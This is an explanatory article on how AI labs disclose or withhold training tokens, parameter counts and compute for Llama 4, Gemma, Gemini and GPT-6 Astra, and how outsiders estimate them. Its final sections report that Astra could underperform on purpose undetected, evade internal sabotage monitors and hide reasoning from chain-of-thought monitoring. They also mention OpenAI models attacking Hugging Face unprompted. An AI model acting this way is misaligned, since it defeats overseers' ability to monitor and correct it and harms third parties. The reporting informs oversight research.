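Llama 4's token counts are harder to interpret. Meta's launch post says the overall data mixture was more than 30 trillion tokens. Scout processed about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick about 22 trillion. Scout may have trained on much of the mixture twice, or the mixture may have been much larger than 30 trillion. Maverick can't have trained on all of it. Hugging Face, the site where most people download open models, added to the confusion by announcing that both models had trained on "up to 40 trillion tokens".

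The effect of repeating training data depends on how many times it is repeated. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with different amounts of repetition. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher prediction error than a model of the same size trained on one pass over 178 billion different tokens. Further passes helped less and less, and by about forty passes they added almost nothing.

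Their largest runs processed 900 billion tokens. A commenter in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* objected that this is far fewer than Llama 4's 30 trillion, and that nobody has published how well models learn from Instagram and Facebook posts, which are part of Meta's data. The objection is fair, because four passes may be a waste of time for social media posts even if they are harmless for good web text.

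Later work suggests that the limit also depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens of text but put no cap on compute. With ordinary settings, their models began to memorise the text after too many passes. They then raised weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising, to about thirty times its usual value, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to do as well. The experiment was tiny compared with frontier training, so the exact figure may not hold at that scale.

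Developers can also have a model rewrite a text in different words. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tested this for its model Kimi K2 and published the results in its 2025 technical report. It trained an early version of the model on the same knowledge in three ways and then asked it short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
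| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

All three methods use roughly the same number of tokens, and the rewritten versions add no new facts. A developer could report the ten versions as ten times as much data as the original, which would be correct as a count of tokens processed.

The quality of the training text can matter more than the number of tokens. *DataComp-LM* (Li and colleagues, 2024) used a small classifier to pick out the best pages from a huge collection of web text, and trained a 7B model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 64% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Gemma 7B also scored 64% after 6 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as the DataComp-LM model, and scored 67%, three percentage points higher. MMLU is only one exam, though, and the models differ in other ways.

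*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, combines data quality and rewriting. A 3B model trained on 180 billion tokens of the company's rewritten web text beat an 8B model trained on as many tokens from an older synthetic dataset. DatologyAI sells this kind of service, so it had a reason to pick a comparison that favored its data.

### What distillation adds to a token

Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and every version of Gemma 3, by distillation from a larger model, which changes what the smaller model learns from each token.

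Suppose the training text reads "She ordered a cup of tea", and the model has reached "cup of". In ordinary pretraining the right answer is "tea" and everything else is wrong, including "coffee". In distillation a larger model, the teacher, reads the same words and gives a probability for each possible next token, perhaps 50% for "coffee", 40% for "tea" and 3% for "soup". The smaller model, the student, learns to match the whole list. Training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

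loss = − Σ P_teacher(x) × log P_student(x)

Here x runs over the possible next tokens. In ordinary pretraining the sum has only one term, for the token that actually came next. For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 tokens from the teacher's list at each position, out of a vocabulary of 262,000. The student therefore learned from up to 256 probabilities at each position instead of one right answer.

*Gemma 2* includes a direct test. Google trained a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with a 7B teacher. The ordinary model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks and the distilled one 67.7. Google also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is hesitating between, so lower is better:

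| Parameters | Ordinary training | With a 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

With a teacher, the model of 400 million parameters did as well as the ordinary model of a billion.

Gemma 2's 2B model was trained on a third fewer tokens than its predecessor, 2 trillion instead of 3 trillion, but its average over eight benchmarks rose from 44 to 50. Google attributes the improvement to distillation, though it also changed parts of the architecture. The 27B models were also trained differently, despite their similar token counts. Gemma 2's had ordinary pretraining on 13 trillion tokens, while Gemma 3's was trained on 14 trillion and also learned from a teacher model's probabilities.

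The count also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. Training a 2B student takes about 12 billion operations per token by the usual formula. Running a 7B teacher to produce its probabilities takes another 14 billion, so the formula would leave out more than half of the compute. The teacher's own training tokens aren't in the student's count either, although some of what the teacher learned from them ends up in the student.

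### Tokens per parameter

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training data. After training over 400 models, they concluded that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

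Llama 1 65B had 21 training tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained the smaller Llama 1 models well past that ratio, and *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13B version beat GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger. Llama 3 8B had 1,900 tokens per parameter, almost a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio.

Chinchilla's rule gives the best model size and token count for a fixed amount of training compute, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By the rule, the best use of that compute would have been a model with about 77 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model might well have been better, but it would need almost ten times as much computation per word and wouldn't fit on a laptop. For a model that millions of people will use, training a small model for longer is cheaper overall.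 *Cabrita* (2023), a paper on adapting language models to other languages, gives the same justification for Llama 1.

Training on more tokens brings diminishing returns. Google wrote in *Gemma 2* that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1 or 2%, so it tried distillation.

Google also says in the Gemma 2 paper that it trained the 2B and 9B models on more than 50 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, which is a little high. The paper treats 500 billion tokens as ten times the optimum for a 2B model, so the optimum is 50 billion and the model's 2 trillion training tokens are 40 times that. At exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the multiples would be 50 for the 2B model and about 44 for the 9B.

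For an MoE model, the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on whether you count active or stored parameters. Scout has 2,350 tokens per active parameter and 370 per stored parameter. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the two ratios are about 670 and 21, so the same model can be described as trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio or almost exactly at it.

### Scout and Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on the same day, and both use 17 billion parameters per token. Scout was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Maverick is the stronger model. The scores below are for the base models, before post-training. MATH consists of competition problems, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks.

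| | Scout | Maverick | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 22 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 405 billion |
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | 405 billion |
| MMLU | 79.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| MATH | 50.3 | 61.2 | 53.5 |
| MBPP | 67.8 | 77.6 | 74.4 |

After post-training, Maverick still beat Scout on almost every benchmark in Meta's card. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 69.8 to Scout's 57.2. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on well under half as many tokens as Scout, also beat Scout's base model on all five text benchmarks in the card.

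The token counts themselves look sound. Meta reports using 5.0 million GPU hours to train Scout and 2.38 million to train Maverick, on Nvidia H100 chips. Combined with the token counts, these figures imply speeds of about 230 and 260 trillion operations per second per chip, which are plausible and close to each other.

Maverick's main advantage is probably its size. It has almost four times as many total parameters as Scout, so it can store more of what it learns, though it uses no more compute per token. Meta also distilled Maverick during pretraining from a larger teacher model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Meta's launch post credits Behemoth for the quality of both models but describes the distillation process only for Maverick. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of extra tokens, though it does show that ranking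 the two models by token count would give the wrong order.

### Effective, active and stored sizes

Size labels need the same care as token counts. The Llama 4 card gives Maverick's size as "17Bx128E", meaning 17 billion active parameters and 128 routed experts. Multiplying the two numbers would give about 2.2 trillion, but the model has 400 billion parameters in total. The card introduces Maverick as "a 17 billion parameter model" and gives the total only in the table below. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains the difference in a footnote.

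Gemma's labels used to be simple but loose. Gemma 7B has 8.5 billion parameters, counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Gemma 4 has two new kinds of label:

| Gemma 4 model | Meaning of the letter | Size in the label | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Effective | 2.3 billion | 5.1 billion |
| E4B | Effective | 4.5 billion | 8 billion |
| 26B A4B | Active | 3.8 billion | 25.2 billion |

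The "E" models have an extra lookup table in every layer. Each table holds a short list of numbers for each of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the layer reads only the list for the current token. In E2B, these tables have 2.34 billion parameters across 35 layers, or 256 per token in each layer, so the model looks up only about 9,000 of them for any one token. The "effective" size excludes these tables, which resemble the Engram tables that DeepSeek left out of its headline figure for V4.1-Flash.

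In Google's own breakdown of E2B, the main layers have 1.87 billion parameters and the ordinary token table has 0.4 billion, which together give the effective size of 2.3 billion. The extra tables bring the total to 4.6 billion. The card gives 5.1 billion "with embeddings", which the sum reaches only if it includes another 0.46 billion for the parts that process images and sound.

26B A4B is an ordinary MoE model that sends each token through one shared expert and eight of its 128 routed experts. The card lists 25.2 billion total parameters, while the technical report lists 26 billion. The part that processes images has about 0.55 billion parameters, which would account for most of the difference.

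The two labels have different consequences for anyone who wants to run the models. The router in 26B A4B may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be in fast memory. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 52 gigabytes for the whole model at 16 bits per parameter and 7.6 gigabytes for the active part. The model works almost as fast as one with 4 billion parameters, but a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory can't run it at that precision.

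For E2B the same table lists 4.6 gigabytes, which is exactly two bytes for each of the 2.3 billion effective parameters. The extra tables would need about as much again. Google presumably leaves them out of the figure because a phone can keep them in slower storage and fetch the few numbers it needs. They still take up space in the download.

Efficiency claims also depend on which parameters are counted. Google writes that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B "with 10x less parameters". Gemma 3 27B has nearly twelve times as many parameters as E2B's effective count, but only about five times as many as its stored count.

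## Gemini: an architecture named without its size

Gemini is a closed family of models, so nobody outside Google can count its parameters, as anyone can with Gemma. Google names the type of architecture the main Gemini models use but doesn't give their size. It has published the sizes of a few small ones. The two Gemini Nano models of 2023, which run on phones, have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B has its size in its name.

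### The Gemini 2.5 report

The Gemini Team's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the 2.5 models, including Pro and the smaller Flash, as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers that accept text, images and audio. Google writes that changes to the architecture helped these models outperform Gemini 1.5, but it doesn't name the changes. The architecture section doesn't give the number of parameters, layers or experts.

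Google used distillation for the Flash models and smaller models. Storing the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so Google kept only k probabilities at each position. Google doesn't give k or identify the teacher.

The hardware section has more figures. Google trained the models on its own TPU v5p chips, using "multiple" groups of 8,960 chips in several data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The software repeated about 0.25% of the training steps because their results looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware errors, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. Google doesn't say how many groups of chips it used or how long the run lasted, and a reader would need both figures to estimate training compute.

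Google reports that 93.4% of the run's time went on TPU computations. This figure measures how much of the time the chips were computing, not how fast they worked. A chip can run constantly and still do only 40% of the operations per second that it could in theory.

Google lists SFT, reward modelling (training a model to score answers) and RL as its post-training methods. After Gemini 1.5, it increased the compute for RL and made more use of rewards that a program can verify, along with rewards based on another model's judgment, but it doesn't say by how much.

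### What the Gemini 3 Pro card kept, added and left out

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises "more essential information" than the company's earlier cards had. The card is eight pages long, and its architecture paragraph repeats the one from the Gemini 2.5 report almost word for word, with the same eight citations.

| | Gemini 2.5 report | Gemini 3 Pro card |
|---|---|---|
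| Architecture | Sparse MoE, no sizes | Sparse MoE, no sizes |
| Training data | Kinds of data | Kinds of data and a list of sources |
| Chips | TPU v5p, in groups of 8,960 | "TPUs" |
| Hardware failures | Several percentages | None given |
| Post-training | SFT, reward modelling and RL, with more compute for RL | Kinds of data, including theorem-proving data for RL |
| Knowledge cutoff | January 2025 | January 2025 |

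The main addition is a list of data sources: public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed data, data from users of Google's products, data from Google's own business and staff, and synthetic data. Google gives no proportions, so the list would fit a model trained on 1% synthetic data as well as one trained on 60%. The card also mentions honouring robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should avoid. The equivalent passage in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card doesn't mention robots.txt.

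In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google responded to a question about which of its products supply training data by saying that detailed reporting on datasets could create security vulnerabilities. It scored zero on that question. This reason for withholding details has some force for data, since an attacker who knew the sources might try to plant material in them. It is much harder to apply to a parameter count, and Google publishes exact counts for Gemma.

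The description of the chips is vaguer partly because it comes from a model card rather than a technical report. The Gemini 2.5 Flash card also mentions only "TPUs", but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from the same generation, directs readers to the technical report. The Gemini 3 Pro card doesn't mention a technical report on Gemini 3. Google had named its chips from the start. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google trained Gemini 1.0 on a mixture of TPU v4 and v5e.

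Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides some information on Gemini's post-training. An interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them SFT with Gemini's own mix of examples, and compared them with the released models. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, while RL seems to contribute less. It warned that this may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. Readers could not have worked out these relative contributions from the Gemini 3 Pro card, which lists SFT and RL side by side as safety measures.

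### Cards that refer to other cards

Google updates Gemini often, and many of the newer cards have little of their own to offer on architecture. A reader who wants to know how Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash has to go back through four cards:

1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, refers to the card for 3.6 Flash.
2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, refers to the card for 3.5 Flash.
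3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), from May, refers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash.
4. The Gemini 3 Flash card dates from December 2025.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. These references suggest the models in each line share a basic design, though "based on" could mean anything from a little extra training to a substantial rebuild.

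The 3.5 Flash card also refers to the older card for its training data. Google presumably trained 3.5 Flash on something new, since it would otherwise behave exactly like its predecessor, but the card doesn't describe any new material. The safety scores are new because Google ran those tests again.

Some cards lack even the MoE label. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that generates video, describes the architecture only as "transformer-based", so the model could be dense or sparse.

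As of its 5 November 2026 entry, Google DeepMind's index had a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October, but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) had announced on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google released a third model on 18 November with *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The card for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro was also late. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that it came out weeks after the model and that an AI governance expert called it "meager".

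Google DeepMind also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has more than 90 pages. Its subsection on model training is about one page long and belongs to a chapter on safety measures, so it is an unlikely place to find a parameter count.

### What "sparse mixture-of-experts" leaves open

The label means that the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it has both a total and an active parameter count.

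Both sizes remain unknown, as do the number of experts and layers. The eight papers Google cites for the term show how wide a range of models it covers. One describes Google's Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert and has 1.6 trillion parameters in its largest version. Another describes the French company Mistral's Mixtral, which sends each token to two of eight experts and has 47 billion parameters.

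Here are two invented models that would both fit Google's description:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 100 |
| Experts per layer | 64 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 8 |
| Parameters per expert | 10 million | 100 million |
| Parameters outside the experts | 2 billion | 40 billion |
| Total parameters | 22.5 billion | 2,600 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.3 billion | 120 billion |
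| Compute to train on 15 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The sizes come from the same calculation as for V4-Pro. Model A's experts, for example, have 32 × 64 × 10 million parameters, and the model's other 2 billion parameters bring the total to 22.5 billion.

At eight bits per parameter, Model A needs 22.5 gigabytes of memory and would fit on a good graphics card. Model B needs 2,600 gigabytes, so it would take 19 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold it. At the chip speed and rental price from DeepSeek-V3's report, Model A would cost about $500,000 to train and Model B about $18 million.

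Google's explanation of the format, *Explore a model card*, gives "transformer-based" and "diffusion" as examples of an architecture, so the field only has to name a broad type. Google is more specific about its open models. Gemma 4 26B A4B is also a sparse MoE model, but outsiders know its total and active parameter counts, its 128 routed experts and, according to ApX's specifications, its 30 layers.

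### Knowledge cutoffs and context windows

Gemini cards usually include a knowledge cutoff and a context window. Both are useful to customers, but people sometimes infer too much from them.

A knowledge cutoff is roughly the date of the newest material in the main training data. It shows that Google was still training the model after that date, but not when training began, how much data there was or how much of it came from the final months.

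Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both have a cutoff of January 2025. Google says in the Gemini 3 Pro card that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so the shared date doesn't mean it is the older model with more post-training. Google may have reused a dataset, or built a new one from documents of the same period. Even the smallest version of Gemma 4 has the same cutoff, so models with the same date can differ greatly in size.

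Post-training data can be newer than the cutoff. An EU form on training data asks for the latest date on which the developer collected data. For Gemma 4, Google gave the January 2025 knowledge cutoff, which is slightly different, and added that it might update models after that date. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, a page in a software directory, reports that Google gives no cutoff for that model.

A context window of a million tokens means that Google designed the model to work with very long inputs and probably trained it on some. The window's length doesn't reliably indicate the model's size, its quality or how much text it was trained on. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in the 2.5 report, has the same length of window as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the older, weaker Gemini 1.5 Pro has a window of two million tokens.

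The amount of material that fits in the window can also change while its size in tokens stays the same. Google trained the 2.5 models to use 66 tokens per video frame instead of 258, so a million tokens cover about three hours of video instead of one.

### Guessing size from price

Google doesn't publish the sizes, so other people estimate them. Thompson (2026), an analyst who keeps a table of more than 800 models, combines prices, benchmark scores, the chips a company has, comparisons with open-weight models, and news or private tips. An entry of 2 trillion parameters in the table means between 1 and 3 trillion.

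A model with more active parameters costs more to run, but its price doesn't reliably show how many it has, because companies can set prices however they like. TrustList gives Neon's standard price as $3 per million input tokens. Customers who can wait for their answers pay $1.50, and those who want priority pay $5.40, so the price for the same model varies by a factor of 3.6.

Introductory offers also make it harder to estimate size from price. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost*, reported that Neon would cost 50% more than Carbon until 30 November 2026 and 25% less from 1 December, when Carbon's introductory rates ended. If those percentages apply to the $3 price, Carbon's price rose from $2 to $4. Anyone estimating size from price would have thought Neon was larger than Carbon in November and smaller in December.

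### A worked estimate from speed

Output speed depends more on engineering and less on marketing. To write one token, a computer has to read every active parameter from memory, so its memory speed sets a limit:

active parameters ≤ memory speed ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

Gemma 4 26B A4B is a good test because its active parameter count, 3.8 billion, is public. According to AI Productivity's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Pack Multimodal Smarts Into Laptop-Sized Packages*, early testers ran it at about 60 tokens per second on a Mac Studio with an M1 Ultra chip. Apple lists that chip's memory bandwidth as 800 gigabytes per second, so it could read at most about 13.3 gigabytes from memory per token (800 ÷ 60).

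The next step requires an assumption about how many bits each parameter takes up. The article doesn't say, and people who run models at home often compress them to four bits. It also matters how much of the chip's memory speed the software actually achieves:

| Bits per parameter | Estimate at full memory speed | Estimate at half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.7 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 8 | 13.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
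| 4 | 26.7 billion | 13.3 billion |

The estimate quadruples when we go from 16 bits to four. Only one of the six estimates is close to 3.8 billion, and someone who didn't already know the size couldn't tell which one. The estimate of 26.7 billion could easily mislead someone because it is close to the model's total of 25.2 billion. The match is a coincidence, since this method measures only active parameters.

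Readers have to guess more about how a closed model is served. Google can speed up a model by splitting it across many chips that read their shares of the weights at the same time. It can serve many customers in one batch, which makes better use of the chips but may slow each answer. It can also use speculative decoding to produce several tokens each time the chips read the main model's weights.

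Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has combined speed and price in this way. According to Thompson, its researcher Ege Erdil estimated that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has about 200 billion total parameters. Erdil warned that the estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2", so the total could be anywhere from 100 to 400 billion.

### Estimating compute from chips

For training compute, Epoch AI uses the formula from the section on DeepSeek, or multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Gemini 2.5's report gives a start on the chip calculation. A TPU v5p can do at most 459 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and "multiple" groups of 8,960 chips means at least two. The share of the maximum speed and the number of days are guesses:

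- Two groups for 60 days at 40% of maximum speed: 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Four groups for 100 days at 40% of maximum speed: 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Neither is a good estimate of what Google used, and nothing in the report favours one over the other. Even an exact figure for compute wouldn't reveal the model's size, because 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train 100 billion active parameters on 28 trillion tokens, or 200 billion on 14 trillion.

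This kind of dependence can be hard to see in published tables. Thompson estimates tokens by multiplying the parameter estimate by a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, then considering other evidence. If the parameter estimate is double the true value and nothing else corrects it, the token estimate will also be double, and compute calculated from the two will be four times too high.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

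Benchmark scores can also be a clue to a model's size, since larger models usually do better. In 2021 Leo Gao, a researcher with the volunteer group EleutherAI, tested four models that OpenAI sold as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Gao compared their scores with those that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported for models of eight known sizes, and concluded that Ada had 350 million parameters and Babbage 1.3 billion.

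This worked because all the models came from one family with similar training. It often fails across families and generations. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Flash base model beat a predecessor with more than twice as many parameters, so a reader who judged size by scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Bojie Li of Pine AI proposed a way to estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026). A model can't work out where an obscure person was born the way it can work out a maths problem, so it has to store that fact in its parameters. Li measured how many such facts 89 open-weight models could recall, fitted a curve relating recall to size, and used the curve to estimate the sizes of closed models. In Li's results, as Thompson reproduces them, each extra 4.4 percentage points of accuracy doubles the estimated size.

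The estimates have wide ranges. Li estimates that o1 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 10.3 trillion. Erdil's range stops at 400 billion, so the two don't overlap. Thompson suggests that Li's method measures how much factual knowledge a model contains, which can exceed what its parameter count would predict if the training data was unusually rich in facts. If that's right, Li's result isn't really a parameter count.

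The estimates also differ widely between related models, with GPT-5 at 4.1 trillion parameters and GPT-5.1 at 1.3 trillion. OpenAI may have switched to a much smaller model, or changes in post-training may have made the newer one less likely to guess.

### Estimates that new information later tested

Developers rarely reveal a model's size after others have guessed it, so few guesses can be checked. The best check came on 15 November 2025, when Elon Musk said that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model.

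| Model | Estimate | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 3 trillion | Thompson, before the disclosure | Correct |
| Grok-4 | 3 trillion | Thompson, before the disclosure | Correct |
| Grok-3 | 2.1 trillion (0.7 to 6.3) | Li, after the disclosure | 30% too low, but within the range |
| Grok-4 | 3.2 trillion (1.1 to 9.4) | Li, after the disclosure | 7% too high |

Thompson's record is impressive but amounts to one success, not two. xAI had already said that Grok-4 was Grok-3 with further post-training, so anyone who was right about one would be right about the other. Thompson also chose which cases to present and receives private information from some labs, so it's hard to tell how much of the result came from the method. Li's estimates show how noisy measurements of recall are. The two Groks have the same number of parameters, but Li's estimate is 50% higher for one than for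 the other.

A different method also supported Gao's estimates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of a model, or how many numbers represent each token inside it, by sending it carefully chosen requests. Ada's width was 1,024 and Babbage's was 2,048, which match the widths of the GPT-3 models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

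Leaked figures have been less reliable. In 2021 the head of the chipmaker Cerebras told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. The number spread widely until OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed it. In 2023 SemiAnalysis reported about 1.8 trillion, which many people now accept, though OpenAI has never confirmed it.

In October 2023, a paper by Microsoft researchers listed ChatGPT as having 20 billion parameters. Many readers took this for an accidental leak, because Microsoft was OpenAI's closest partner. The researchers then withdrew the paper and explained that they had taken the number from a Forbes article and had no inside knowledge.

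There is no disclosed parameter count to check the Gemini 2.5 estimates against. Li estimates 1.2 trillion parameters for Pro (range 387 billion to 3.4 trillion) and 207 billion for Flash (range 69 billion to 617 billion). The ranges overlap, so the recall test alone can't show that the two models differ in size, but Google's report does, since it includes Flash among the smaller models.

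## GPT-6 Astra: a system card that leaves out architecture

OpenAI once published the kind of detail that Google now withholds for Gemini. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and 300 billion training tokens, and listed five datasets with their shares of the training mix. Readers could check the stated compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, because multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by 6 gives 3.15 × 10²³.

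OpenAI stopped disclosing most architectural details with GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report describes the model as a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It omits the model's size, the rest of the architecture, the hardware, the training compute and how the dataset was built. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason for the time being.

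The table shows what OpenAI has given in its passages on data and training since then.

| Document | Size | Training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper (2020) | 175 billion parameters, 96 layers | Five datasets, with shares | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 report (2023) | Undisclosed | Public and licensed data | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5 card (2025) | Undisclosed | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers | Undisclosed |
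| GPT-6 Astra card (2026) | Undisclosed | "Diverse datasets" | Undisclosed |

### From the GPT-5 card to the Astra card

The GPT-5 card of August 2025 has about a hundred words on data. It lists the three groups of sources in the table and describes filtering for quality, filtering to reduce personal information, and safety classifiers used to keep out harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. The Astra card replaces this with one 23-word sentence that omits the sources and the classifiers and, of the earlier reasons for filtering, mentions only personal information. OpenAI may still do everything it described in 2025, but readers can't tell from the card alone. It gives the types and quantities of data in a separate form that EU law requires.

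The next paragraph, on reasoning models, is almost the same in both cards and would fit any reasoning model OpenAI has released. The third and last paragraph of OpenAI's section on Astra's data and training explains why test scores for older models may differ from those published at their launch, and describes neither the data nor the training.

The Astra card also contains some facts about training outside its training section. In the safety overview, OpenAI mentions alignment improvements that range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. In the robustness section, it describes training the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Readers can find these passages by searching the card for "training", but they won't find any sizes.

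OpenAI discloses much more about models whose weights it releases. In its card for gpt-oss, two open-weight models from August 2025, OpenAI describes the layout of the attention layers and a tokenizer with 201,088 entries. It gives the amount of training text only as "trillions" of tokens, but it also states that the larger model has 5.1 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train. Those hours would cover about 84 trillion tokens at the chip speed from DeepSeek-V3's report, or about 50 trillion at 200 trillion operations per second per chip. Both estimates are too high if the hours include much post-training, but they are much more specific than "trillions", and nobody can make similar estimates for Astra.

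### The report of recurrent depth

About two days before Astra's release on 3 September 2026, The Information reported, citing inside sources, that the model used "recurrent depth". A model of this kind, also called a looped transformer, passes tokens through some of the same layers more than once. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune on the day of the release, explained the worry. Companies watch for unwanted behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought. If the model does more of its reasoning inside the layers, less of it may appear in the text.

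Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed "one of the few redlines" that AI companies have. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what happened. Other experts Kahn interviewed were less concerned about Astra itself. They feared that it would make the technique normal and that other companies would take it further.

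Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

OpenAI then released the model, and its own documents confirmed part of the concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the system card, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests with such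 instructions, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

It remains slightly unclear whether Astra is looped at all. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, described the looping as a rumour without official confirmation, but "highly likely". According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which amounts to admitting some use. Pachocki's quoted words don't go that far, and would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. Looping in Astra is therefore best described as "reported". OpenAI has not disclosed the number of loops or the share of layers involved.

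### How a looped transformer works

Raschka's simplest example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 with 22 layers. A token passes through all 22 in order, as in any transformer, and the result then goes back into the first layer for a second pass. This gives 44 processing steps with 22 sets of parameters, so step 23 reuses the parameters of layer 1. The second pass doesn't repeat the first, because the numbers that represent the token have changed by then.

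ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 steps. The design includes a learned gate that can select the output of an earlier pass, but the released software still computes all four passes.

Looping saves memory for weights, since the computer stores 22 layers instead of 44. But running 22 layers twice still takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 different layers once, in both training and use. Looping also doesn't reduce the memory that attention needs for earlier tokens, because each pass produces its own intermediate results. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing those results between passes, which halved this memory but made the model worse. They also tried a third pass and found that the small gain wasn't worth the extra computation.

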